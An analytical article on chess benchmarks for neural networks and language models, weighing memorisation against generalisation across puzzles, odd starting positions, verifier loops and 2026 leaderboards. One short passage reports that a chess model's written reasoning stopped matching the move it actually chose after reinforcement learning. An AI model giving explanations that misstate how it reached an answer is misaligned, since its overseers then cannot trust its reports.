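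The network's 96.5% legal-move rate on the starting positions is much weaker evidence than it appears. At the start of a Chess960 game, every pawn can advance one or two squares whatever pieces stand behind it, so a program that always answered "d2d4" would score 100%. Of the network's 959 answers, 851 were legal pawn moves, including 695 that moved the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares. On the other 108 boards, where the legality of its answer depended on the placement of the pieces, it made 74 legal knight moves and 34 illegal moves, a legal rate of only about 69%.

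The network's choice of openings also looks like habit. Stockfish played those two pawn moves on only 267 of the boards and spread its choices much more widely, because different arrangements call for different openings. The network picked one of Stockfish's ten best moves 88.8% of the time, but there are only 20 legal first moves, and neither player often chose the eight that move a pawn just one square. A random choice among the other 12 could be in the top ten up to 83% of the time.

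In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect ideas such as control of the centre in the internal activity of DeepMind's own network. They then applied the probes to 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled. With their best method, accuracy for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They concluded that the network relies on memorized patterns.

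Lomasov and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite support this. They describe the typical loss of accuracy as 10% to 20%, but their results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points. A probe can also fail in Chess960 because it learned accidental features of ordinary positions, even if the network still represents the concept equally well. They also write that the network's play collapses in Chess960, but they didn't measure its play.

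The 240-point loss against Stockfish is better evidence for the sceptical side. It doesn't contradict the good results on legality, because how a knight moves depends on a few squares, while the value of a move can depend on the whole board. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the 2026 conference version of the study by Mészáros and colleagues, is more cautious than the original, describing the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

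The network's successes complicate tests of general language models more than its failures do. Suppose a company secretly passed its model's chess games to a network like this one, and an outsider tried to expose it with boards containing three queens. The hidden network would make a legal move about 97% of the time. Legal play on strange boards therefore does not prove general reasoning, since a chess-only network can do it too. Even the small networks trained on strings of a's and b's could extend a rule beyond their training data.

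A few contradictory answers on equivalent boards wouldn't prove that a model contains no engine, because chess engines also give inconsistent evaluations. If a position has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or mirroring the board produces an equivalent position. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied such changes to 200,000 positions and had Leela Chess Zero evaluate them, with search, on a scale from −1 to 1. Leela's evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Stockfish also had failures, though engines are much more consistent on ordinary positions.

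### Rules the network never learned

Changing the rules of chess is a separate and harder test than setting up an unusual position, such as a board with three queens, where the normal rules still apply. Mészáros and colleagues ran this test with Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate as usual, but Black has to capture every white piece to win.

In Horde, 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it finished last against five weak levels of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants. It won 76 of 500 games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 as the number of wins as Black, but its table of individual results shows that 76 is the total.) On Lichess, its Horde rating was 1178, higher than those of only 8.4% of players.

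Mészáros and colleagues write that the network learns, when playing Black, that capturing pieces is an advantage. But its weights didn't change during these games, so the habit must have come from ordinary chess, where winning material is usually good. Capturing also happens to serve Black's goal in Horde. The network's input couldn't specify that goal, because a FEN line has no field for the rules of the game.

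The same kind of network can learn different skills depending on the game it is trained on. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single design to learn Go, chess and shogi, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

The chess-only network would make the same move in a given position under ordinary rules or those of atomic chess, where a capture also destroys most of the pieces around it, but a general language model can read the new rules in its prompt. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* tested general models on identical positions under both sets of rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave away 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning chance under the atomic rules as under the ordinary ones. Their performance collapsed when the prompt left out the rules, so they were using the written rules, though not very well.

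## A small puzzle solver that beats larger chess-trained models

Developers often present a high score on chess puzzles as evidence that a language model understands chess. One way to check this is to train a much smaller model only to solve puzzles and give it the same test. If it scores as well, the score alone can't show that the larger model has any broader understanding. Ethan Tang's *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) applied this check to language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, using KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, as the small puzzle solver.

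### The larger models

ChessGPT is the oldest of these models. In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) continued training RedPajama, a general model with about 3 billion parameters, on 28 million chess documents. These included 17.5 million online games, 3 million games between engines and 3.2 million Lichess puzzles, along with books, forum posts and video transcripts. One of the team's tests was finding a checkmate in one move, which they describe as measuring the capacity to "comprehend and apply the rules of chess". ChessGPT-Base succeeded 26.5% of the time, and 71.4% with a prompt stating that a checkmate was available.

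In *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained ChessLLM on positions paired with the best move. They reported a rating of 1788 in full games, with up to ten attempts at each move. Ethan Tang recalculated the rating as 1530. Zhang and colleagues didn't release the model, so KinGPT's results include no comparison with it.

C1-4B writes a short explanation before it gives its move. Zhenwei Tang, Wen and colleagues built it from a general Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that solved almost none of their puzzles (*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, 2026). For each training puzzle, Stockfish supplied the solution, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote an explanation that reached it as if the answer were unknown. Training on 39,609 of these explanations raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 40.9%. The researchers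 then trained it on another 39,585 puzzles with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did before a right answer. This raised its accuracy to 48.1%, above the 40.8% that Gemini 3 Flash scored without seeing the solutions.

### KinGPT and the mate puzzles

KinGPT reads a position in FEN, one character at a time, and outputs a move. Its training data contains positions and best moves but no ordinary language. Ethan Tang trained three versions: Woodpecker on 13,341,057 positions from Lichess puzzles, Beaver on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself, and Chimera on both sets combined.

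The main test had 300 Lichess puzzles, 100 each with a forced checkmate in one, two and three moves. A mate in three requires three right moves, so the test contained 600 positions. (The paper's abstract calls them 600 puzzles.) A move counted as right if it matched the Lichess solution or if Stockfish confirmed that it led to mate just as fast. Each model had one attempt per position:

| Model | Legal moves | Right move | Whole puzzle solved |
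|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Chimera | 99.5% | 84.6% | 74.5% |
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 98.5% | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 28.3% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 27.9% | 16.1% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3% | 21.3% | 10.9% |
| RedPajama 3B | 19.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last two columns show midpoints of confidence intervals, which are slightly closer to 50% than the raw scores. The raw share of correct moves is about 85.0% for Chimera, 27.7% for ChessGPT-Base and 1.7% for Beaver, so using midpoints makes little difference here.

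Ethan Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's training data. ChessGPT had trained on 3.2 million puzzles from the same database, and any overlap with the test puzzles would have helped it. The prompt probably hurt its performance. It described the model as a chess engine, gave a FEN line and asked for the best move, whereas the puzzles in ChessGPT's training data were worded differently and named the tactical theme. The form of the prompt had already made a large difference with OpenAI's models. With ten attempts per position, ChessGPT-Base found the right move in 58.7% of positions, so its single answers understate what it had learned. Even so, KinGPT-Chimera did much better with one attempt.

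Announcing the checkmate raised ChessGPT-Base's accuracy only from 27.9% to 30.5% in these tests. Ethan Tang suggests that chess-trained models may be sensitive to the prompt's format or the puzzle's difficulty. The two experiments differed in both, because Feng and colleagues gave the model full game records and asked only for mates in one. The results don't contradict each other, but they show that the jump to 71.4% can't be relied on in other tests.

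### Twenty themes, two sets of puzzles

KinGPT-Chimera also beat C1-4B, by 70.3% to 53.6%, on puzzles covering 20 tactical themes such as forks and pins. Only the first move counted. The 53.6% looks inconsistent with the 48.1% that Tang, Wen and colleagues give as C1-4B's overall result, but both are correct. Their test had 900 puzzles, of which 500 covered the 20 themes and 400 covered four levels of difficulty. C1-4B solved 268 of the first group and 165 of the second:

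268/500 = 53.6%, and (268 + 165)/900 = 48.1%

The lower figure includes puzzles of a kind that KinGPT never attempted, so 53.6% is the right one to compare with KinGPT's result.

The comparison is still weak because the two models solved different puzzles. C1-4B's developers tested it on a sample of 25 puzzles per theme, while Ethan Tang tested KinGPT on a new sample of 100 per theme. A 17-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance with samples this large, but one set may have been easier. C1-4B also got credit for only one answer per puzzle, whereas KinGPT got credit for alternative moves in positions with a forced mate. On the other hand, C1-4B's prompt listed every piece and every legal move, while KinGPT's input was only the FEN line.

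Results for single themes are much less certain. C1-4B led by a few points on sacrifices and advanced pawns, but those leads are far too small to be meaningful with 25 puzzles per theme. The interval midpoints are also misleading with so few puzzles. C1-4B solved one of its 25 trapped-piece puzzles, or 4%, but the KinGPT paper lists the result as 13.6%.

Ethan Tang wrote the paper before C1-4B's developers published the model. UofTCSSLab's *C1-4B* page now offers it for download with the exact prompt, and reports a score of 48.3% on the developers' 900 puzzles. Anyone can therefore test C1-4B on the public KinGPT sample, after removing the puzzles used to train C1-4B.

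Some language models outscore KinGPT on these themes. Tang, Wen and colleagues report 85.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 78.2% for Gemini 3 Pro on the same 500 puzzles they gave C1-4B. A larger specialist model might match those scores, since DeepMind's chess-only network solved nearly all of its own test puzzles.

### Why the version trained on games failed

KinGPT-Beaver was trained only on positions from games and found the right move 2.2% of the time, no better than picking legal moves at random. Ethan Tang suggests that training on game positions may not easily produce skill at puzzles. Tang also calls the kind of position in the training data a dominant factor in whether a model makes legal moves.

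However, Woodpecker had about 244 times as many positions as Beaver, so the experiment changed both the kind of position and the amount of data. Beaver's positions also came from only 1,050 games, about 52 positions from each, and neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical. If a position and its move take about 70 characters, Beaver went through its training set more than 6,000 times, compared with about 500 for Woodpecker, so too little training wasn't the problem.

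Beaver's 28.3% rate of legal moves suggests that a shortage of data was the main cause of the poor result. Pieces move the same way in games and puzzles, so a network that had learned the rules from game positions should have been able to follow them in puzzles. Karvonen's Chess-GPT learned to move legally from games alone, but it was trained on 16 million of them.

Game positions can also teach puzzle solving, if there are enough of them. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with only 9 million parameters, smaller than KinGPT, on 530 million positions from human games. It completely solved 88.9% of their Lichess puzzles. Like DeepMind's larger network, it was trained with move values and chose only among legal moves. C1-4B's development shows the effect of quantity when the kind of position stays the same. Its accuracy after the first stage of training rose from 20.1% with 8,000 puzzles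 to 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with 39,000.

The kind of position may still matter. Every puzzle has a winning move, and a model trained only on puzzles can learn to favour checks and sacrifices that would be reckless in most games. Two more training runs, one with 54,681 puzzle positions and one with 13 million positions from games, would separate the effect of the kind of position from that of the number of positions.

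### Stockfish as a referee

Ethan Tang also gave the models an outside verifier, using a method called LLM-Modulo. The model has up to ten attempts at each position. One check rejects illegal moves, and another uses Stockfish to reject legal moves that don't bring the mate closer. After a rejection, the software states the problem and lists legal moves. If the move was legal but wrong, it also gives the number of moves the mate should take.

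With this help, RedPajama's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 21.2%, and the share of positions in which it produced a legal move rose from 19.3% to 95.3%. Ethan Tang points out that these gains are comparable to what ChessGPT got from its chess training, at a fraction of the cost. This is a reasonable argument if the goal is to get good moves from a general model.

As a measure of the model's own chess, the result means much less. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of proposing the right move on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With a perfect verifier and *k* attempts, the chance that the system accepts a right answer is

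1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With enough attempts, this approaches 100% for any model that occasionally proposes the right move. Most of the chess knowledge is in the verifier, which can solve all 300 puzzles itself in 0.05 seconds per move.

Suppose a program fails on its first attempt and then picks nine different moves at random from the verifier's list of legal moves. If only one move is right, it would succeed 9/30 = 30% of the time in a position with 30 legal moves, and 22.5% of the time with 40. RedPajama's 21.2% is therefore about what one would expect from copying moves from the list without any knowledge of chess. Its 95.3% rate of legal moves is no more impressive, because the verifier supplies legal moves after the first mistake.

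Ethan Tang didn't test a random player with the same verifier, which would have shown how much RedPajama contributed. *Can Large Language Models Play Games?* (2024) used a similar control on mate puzzles, comparing a language model alone, a search program alone, and the two combined.

Feedback hurt ChessGPT-Base, which found the right move in 58.7% of positions with ten attempts and no comments, but in only 33.8% with the verifier's comments. A likely explanation is that the comments turned the prompt into a kind of text that ChessGPT had rarely seen. Ethan Tang thinks a verifier helps less when a model has already learned some of the same knowledge in training, which could explain a smaller gain but not a 25-point loss.

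A company could run the same loop behind a chat service without telling anyone. The language model would generate every move, but an external engine would select which ones the user saw.

### From "could" to "does"

KinGPT refutes the general claim that a model must understand chess broadly to score well on these puzzles. It doesn't follow that ChessGPT and C1-4B solve them narrowly. In terms of probability, a high score changes the odds that a model has a broad ability as follows:

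new odds = old odds × P(score | broad ability) / P(score | narrow skill)

If a model with a broad ability would get the score 80% of the time and a model with only a narrow skill would get it 10% of the time, the score multiplies the odds of broad ability over narrow skill by 8. If a result like KinGPT's raises the 10% to 60%, the score multiplies those odds by only 1.3. The score is then weak evidence for understanding, though still not evidence against it.

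How much KinGPT should raise the second figure depends on the training data. ChessGPT trained on millions of puzzles, so a narrow skill could easily explain what it can do. C1-4B trained on only about 79,000, while KinGPT-Chimera trained on roughly 170 times as many positions. A fair narrow baseline for C1-4B would be a KinGPT trained on the same 79,000 puzzles, and Beaver's failure with 54,681 positions suggests this model might do badly. C1-4B probably got something useful from its general training. When Tang, Wen and colleagues gave Google's Gemma3-4B the same chess training in place of the Qwen model, it reached only 41.0%.

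The larger models have also been tested on tasks that KinGPT can't attempt. Feng and colleagues gave ChessGPT-Base the moves of a game and the starting square of the next move, and asked for a square the piece could legally reach. Its answers were correct at least 97.7% of the time in real games and at least 92.8% in artificially generated ones. These scores are weak evidence of how well the model plays, but spotting familiar mating patterns wouldn't produce them.

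Ethan Tang attributes the benchmark scores largely to pattern matching, but the experiments don't show how any of the models, including KinGPT, choose their moves. Nobody has examined KinGPT internally. The smaller version of Chess-GPT, which has the same number of parameters as KinGPT (25 million), kept track of the board.

KinGPT is stronger evidence against treating C1-4B's first-move accuracy as "a proxy for the quality of its internal reasoning", as Tang, Wen and colleagues do. KinGPT writes no reasoning and apparently finds more right moves, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a written explanation is sound. C1-4B's reinforcement learning rewarded only the final move, so it didn't check the explanations either. Tang, Wen and colleagues suspect that the explanations don't capture the real logic of the harder puzzles.

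*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports a direct example of this problem in a 7-billion-parameter chess model. Training the model first to predict the best move led to the strongest play, but after reinforcement learning its written reasoning no longer matched the move it chose. Training it first on multi-move sequences led to comparable play, and its reasoning matched its moves.

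Language researchers have already tested whether models use a shortcut that is available to them. In one standard task, a model is given two sentences and must classify the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained a model on only the second sentence, and it was right 70% of the time. A model given both sentences could therefore have used the same shortcut of ignoring the first.

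To test this, they rewrote the context in 600 examples, from this task and a related one, so that the right answer changed. For example, where the second sentence was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the girl's location in the first sentence from a green field to the Sahara. The model with the full input got about three quarters of the edited examples right, so it usually used the context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

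A chess version would start with puzzles that both KinGPT and a larger model solve. The researcher would then add or move one piece so that the familiar tactic fails and another move is best. A model that still plays the old move is probably responding to the familiar pattern. If the larger model finds the new move and KinGPT doesn't, the larger model has an ability that the original puzzles couldn't reveal.

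## General-purpose models on familiar, unfamiliar and random positions

Companies don't disclose the training data for their general-purpose models, so nobody can train a KinGPT on the same chess data as Gemini or Claude for comparison. But anyone can look up how often a position has occurred in human games, which gives a rough idea of how familiar it is to a model trained on the internet. Leonard Pleiss, Maximilian Schiffer and Robert von Weizsäcker used this measure in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (first posted in January 2026 and later revised), testing general-purpose models on 1,500 positions, from well-known openings to boards with pieces scattered at random.

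### Three sets of 500 positions

The 500 familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in Lichess's database of master games. The 500 unfamiliar positions come from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position, excluding any that appear in the database. They look like strange openings, with nearly all the pieces still on the board. The 500 random positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, subject only to basic rules such as where pawns can stand. Many of these could hardly arise in a real game.

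Each model received the position in FEN and had to return a move in two notations, with a short reason, in a fixed format. Except in one test with GPT-5, the models ran with as little reasoning as their developers' services allowed. The researchers used Stockfish to measure each move's centipawn loss, capped at 1,000. An illegal move counted as the full 1,000, the same as losing by checkmate. They divided the average loss on random boards by the average loss on familiar ones and called this ratio the generalization gap. A ratio of 1 would mean a model plays equally well on both.

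Over all three sets, 74.7% of GPT-3.5's moves were illegal, compared with 41.5% of GPT-4o's and 33.8% of GPT-5's. The GPT answers date from September and October 2025, and those from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from March 2026. The share of illegal moves rose from set to set for almost every model:

| Player | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
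| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The GPT rows use the move each model gave as start and target squares, such as "g1f3". The Claude and Gemini rows and the overall figures use the move in ordinary notation, such as "Nf3". For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, switching notation changes the overall rate by four to six percentage points but does not change their order.

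The input format probably matters more than the output notation. In an earlier study, the chat model GPT-3.5 had an illegal-move rate of about 5% when it read a game record as one block of text. Pleiss and colleagues gave it only a FEN line, and most of its moves were illegal even in famous openings. They didn't test any other input format, so their figures may understate what the models can do.

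The generalization gap is harder to interpret than the illegal-move rates. Gemini's average loss rose from 14.0 centipawns on familiar positions to 207.2 on unfamiliar ones and 728.6 on random ones, a ratio of 52. Claude's rose from 34.8 to 434.1 and 829.7, a ratio of only 24, although Claude did worse than Gemini on every set. Playing familiar positions well raises the ratio. With moves in start-and-target notation, the ratio is about 5 for GPT-4o and 31 for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, although GPT-5 played far better on every set. Even Leela, which follows the rules perfectly, has a ratio of about 14, with an average loss of 3.91 on its best set and 53.73 on its worst.

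### Illegal moves and an external engine

An engine considers only legal moves, so a strange position can't raise its illegal-move rate. Engines also accept FEN lines as input, so these requests are about the easiest to pass to Stockfish. If hidden software had passed them on for Claude or Gemini, their illegal-move rates should have been similar to Leela's. Instead, Claude's rose to 72.0% and Gemini's to 51.6%.

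The idea that a hidden engine is used only when the chess looks normal is weak here, because language models need the least help with famous openings, which books and websites discuss widely. This test would not detect a system that called an engine for full game records but not for a lone FEN line. The evidence therefore applies only to positions sent as a lone FEN line, and to these models and settings.

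The illegal moves are also evidence, though weaker, against a good specialist component. The chess-only transformer that Mészáros and colleagues tested made legal moves at least 90% of the time on every set of strange boards. A hidden network like it should have scored well above Claude's 28%, but the boards in the two studies were very different, and the random ones here were unusually hard in one respect.

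The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions and 3.4% of the unfamiliar ones. A player in check may have only two or three legal moves, so a plausible move that ignores the check is nearly always illegal. Depending on the model, positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards. For example, in one position White is in check but has a pawn on b7, one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 tried to promote the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried a knight capture, but both moves ignored the check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning got out of check with a legal move that gave up a winning position, the same move picked by the program that chose legal moves at random.

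Pleiss and colleagues regard illegal moves as their best evidence that the models fail to generalize, because the rules are the same in every position. That is true, but random boards give the models far more chances to make one particular mistake, overlooking a check. In positions without a check, the illegal-move rates still rose from the unfamiliar set to the random one, but less steeply. GPT-4o's rose from 32.7% to 51.7%. The high rates on random boards therefore exaggerate how many kinds of rule-following mistakes the models make. This doesn't weaken the case against a hidden engine, because an engine never overlooks a check.

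### Why weaker moves show less

A fall in move quality can mean that a model relies on familiar patterns, or that the positions are harder. A random board may have several pieces under attack and only one move that saves the game, while in a quiet opening most sensible moves are nearly as good as the best one. Leela's results show that the sets differed in difficulty for an engine too.

The researchers tried to correct for this by leaving out illegal moves and dividing each model's average loss by that of a program choosing legal moves at random from the same set. On familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per legal move, about a quarter of what random play lost. Without more reasoning, none of the GPT models did better than random play on random boards.

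This comparison only partly separates strangeness from difficulty. In a position where only one surprising move works, a fairly good player may do no better than a program picking at random, and an average over such positions would make the player look ignorant of chess. Also, nobody has given people these 500 boards and measured the quality of their moves. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices spotted checks with error rates below 1%, even in an unfamiliar notation. That supports the claim that people keep to the rules on strange boards, but it doesn't show how well they would play on them.

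### Claude's unfinished answers

Some of the illegal moves recorded for Claude were actually unfinished answers. Anthropic's service requires a limit on the length of each answer, and the researchers set it at 1,024 tokens; a typical valid answer took about 120. On 200 of the 500 random boards, Claude ignored the instruction to return only the finished answer, started working through the position in writing and ran into the limit. Almost all of these answers were counted as illegal moves.

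Without the cut-off answers, Claude's illegal-move rate on random boards falls from 72.0% to 54.3%, which is close to Gemini's. The lower figure isn't a fair estimate either, because the excluded answers may come mainly from the boards Claude found hardest. The cut-off answers account for little of the trend. With them excluded, Claude's rate still rises from 2.2% on familiar positions to 16.8% on unfamiliar ones and 54.3% on random ones.

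Claude reached the limit before finishing its answer on 40% of the random boards, one unfamiliar position and no familiar ones. This fits a model that remembers replies to well-known openings and has to work out the others. If a program behind the service were supplying the moves, there would be no obvious reason for unusual boards to lead to longer answers.

### More reasoning

Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 again with moderate reasoning, which let it work through the position before answering. Its average loss fell to 11.72 centipawns on familiar positions and 298.81 on random boards. It made no illegal moves on the familiar and unfamiliar sets. On random boards, it had trouble with the rules mainly when it was in check, where 21.9% of its moves were illegal, compared with 0.9% otherwise.

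It also used far more tokens on strange positions, averaging 3,426 on a familiar position, 11,800 on an unfamiliar one and 16,953 on a random one. Reasoning cut the average loss by 77% on familiar positions and by 65% on random boards. The researchers divided these reductions by the number of tokens and got 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on familiar positions but only 3.8% on random ones. They concluded that this kind of reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

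The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so even if GPT-5 had played every random board perfectly, the result would have been

100% / 16.95 ≈ 5.9% per 1,000 tokens

which is still far below 22.5%. The measure would have shown diminishing returns no matter how well the model reasoned, because the model chose to think longer about harder positions. The average loss of its legal moves on random boards is more revealing. It fell from 537 centipawns to 186, even though the second average covers many more boards, including ones where the model had previously failed to make a legal move.

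On strange boards, the models work slowly, use a lot of computation and succeed only partly. One would expect this from general reasoning without familiar patterns to build on, not from looking up memorized openings or calling an engine.

The same problem affects the claim that progress has slowed. The average loss over all three sets fell from 808 with GPT-3.5 to 540 with GPT-4o and 464 with GPT-5, but GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, its average loss was about 128. Much of what OpenAI improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5 was the ability to reason before answering, and the comparison across generations leaves most of that out.

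### Turning the board around

A position can become unfamiliar without becoming harder. Turning a board by 180 degrees does this when there are no pawns or castling rights, as in the consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a rook on a1, and Black has a king on e8. Before and after the turn, with White to move, the FEN lines are:

`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/R3K3 w - - 0 1`

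`3K3R/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k4 w - - 0 1`

The second line's first field is the original's first field written backwards. White is a rook up and winning in both positions.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this and other transformations to test what they call geometric stability. They asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot to evaluate positions in centipawns instead of choosing moves. One test turned the board and another reflected it from left to right. A third swapped the colours and the side to move, which should keep the size of the evaluation and reverse its sign:

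*E*(position) ≈ −*E*(position with colours swapped)

A fourth test gave the same information in words instead of a FEN line. Each test had 500 pairs of positions, and a pair counted as consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

All six models failed badly when the board was rotated. Grok 4.1 Fast, the most consistent, gave matching evaluations for 10.6% of the pairs, and DeepSeek's chat model for 1.6%. The models were far more consistent when the notation was changed from FEN to a description in words, with matching evaluations for between 54.2% and 97.4% of the pairs. Reflecting the board or swapping the colours still led to many contradictions, though fewer than rotating it did.

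Many of the failures on rotated boards began with misreading the position. The six models refused to evaluate 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions they received between them, and in 1,324 of these refusals they called a legal position illegal or impossible. In 818 cases, they said that one side had more than one king. They refused only 355 times on the same positions before rotation. A FEN line normally starts with Black's pieces and ends with White's, but in 444 of the 500 rotated positions the white king stood on one of the first two rows listed. The models apparently read the line as if the pieces were in their usual arrangement.

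The test has weaknesses. Hu and colleagues made the pawnless positions by playing random moves and then deleting the pawns, so even the unrotated positions were strange. In 223 pairs, castling was possible before the rotation but not after it, though the researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated almost equally. This filter also removed pairs on which Stockfish contradicted itself, so the models' results can't be compared directly with an engine's error rate. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did reason and still failed on rotated boards, but 144 of its requests over the whole study ran out of tokens before it answered. All the answers date from November and December 2025.

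None of these weaknesses explains why a model would report a second king that isn't on the board. An engine would have read both FEN lines correctly. But hidden software might insert an engine's move when someone asks for a move and do nothing when they ask for an evaluation, so these contradictions are weaker evidence against an engine than the illegal moves are.

Hu and colleagues also gave the models 500 illegal boards, with errors such as two white kings or a white pawn on the first rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% of them, GPT-5.1 90.0% and DeepSeek's model only 44.2%. The researchers note that a company might run a rule-based filter in front of its model, which would raise these scores even if the model didn't understand chess. But such a filter wouldn't have rejected legal rotated boards, so a high rejection rate can also come from a model that too readily calls strange positions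 illegal.

### New puzzles from simulated games

The models in these experiments are no longer among the best. For newer ones, the research institute Epoch AI maintains a test of 100 positions that have never appeared anywhere else. According to Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a program creates them by playing six random moves for each side and then letting Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then looks for positions where the player missed the single best move. The program drops those where the best move is an obvious capture. The models receive each position in FEN and may use up to a million tokens before they answer.

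When Epoch AI published the test on 10 December 2025, the best score was below 40%. A revised version replaced it in October 2026, with broadly similar scores. As of 23 November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was 51% and the best score of any model was 79% (Epoch AI, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*). A later results page puts the best score at 83% (Epoch AI, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*). Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model that Pleiss and colleagues tested, scores only 21% (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Claude Opus 4.8, a successor that Anthropic released in May 2026, scores 52% (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.8*).

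Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two solved 75%. One of them had a US federation rating of 2400. With only 20 puzzles, the margin of error on that score is roughly 20 percentage points either way, and the sample was slightly harder than the full set. Still, the best models play at about the level of strong human players who spend about two minutes on each position.

These positions resemble the unfamiliar set more than the random one, since they come from games and keep normal pawn structures. A model can't have memorized them, so scoring 83% requires learned skill that carries over to new positions, or reasoning, or both. The score doesn't measure how well the same model would do with pieces placed at random.

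Claude also had trouble finishing on time here. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens in the first version before submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. The revised version shows the models how many tokens they have left and prompts them for an immediate move if they run out.

### Ratings in 2026

*ChessBench* (2026) gives figures from a leaderboard that in July 2026 rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, higher than any other model. GPT-5.5 was next with 1119. Next to the 1750 that Acher measured for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023, this looks like a collapse. But the two numbers come from different opponents, prompts and rules, and nothing ties their scales together. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own ratings show how much this matters:

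| Leaderboard or study | Date of the figure | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| *ChessBench* | July 2026 | 1149 |
| LLM Chess | April 2026 | 1511 |
| AI Chess Leaderboard (Reasoning) | April 2026 | 1869 |
| Lichess-anchored leaderboard, high reasoning | November 2026 | 2178 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | 2026 | 2201 |

The 1869 and 1511 figures both come from Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that tracks such tables. The 1511 put Gemini 3.1 Pro more than 400 points ahead of GPT-5 on LLM Chess.

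Test design can produce such differences. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) gave the models no record of the game. Before each move, a model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Most models first faced an opponent that moved at random, and many struggled even against it. One version of GPT-4o drew 90% of its 30 games because it couldn't deliver checkmate. The better models then played Komodo Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength and estimated Chess.com ratings. A model's rating is the number at which the Elo formula predicts its actual total score. The best model in the original study, OpenAI's o3 with low reasoning, reached 758.

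Rules about illegal moves can also shift a rating. *ChessBench* reports a "coherence" score, the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. Such a model can lose nearly a fifth of its games for that reason alone if a benchmark ends a game at the first illegal move, but its rating will drop much less if the benchmark allows a second try.

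Converting between the scales wouldn't solve the problem, because the leaderboards also rank the models differently. *ChessBench* put GPT-5.5 only 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, while *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* put it more than 1,500 points behind at every level of reasoning. In Epoch AI's puzzles, OpenAI's model of 23 April 2026, which is probably GPT-5.5 given the date, scored 62% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51%. Finding the best move in a single position is evidently a different skill from getting through a whole game under a particular set of rules.

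The Lichess-anchored leaderboard allows the fairest comparison with 2023, because it includes GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. It ties its scale to engines with known Lichess ratings and gives the models both the current position and the moves so far. On 15 November 2026, its ratings included:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
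| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
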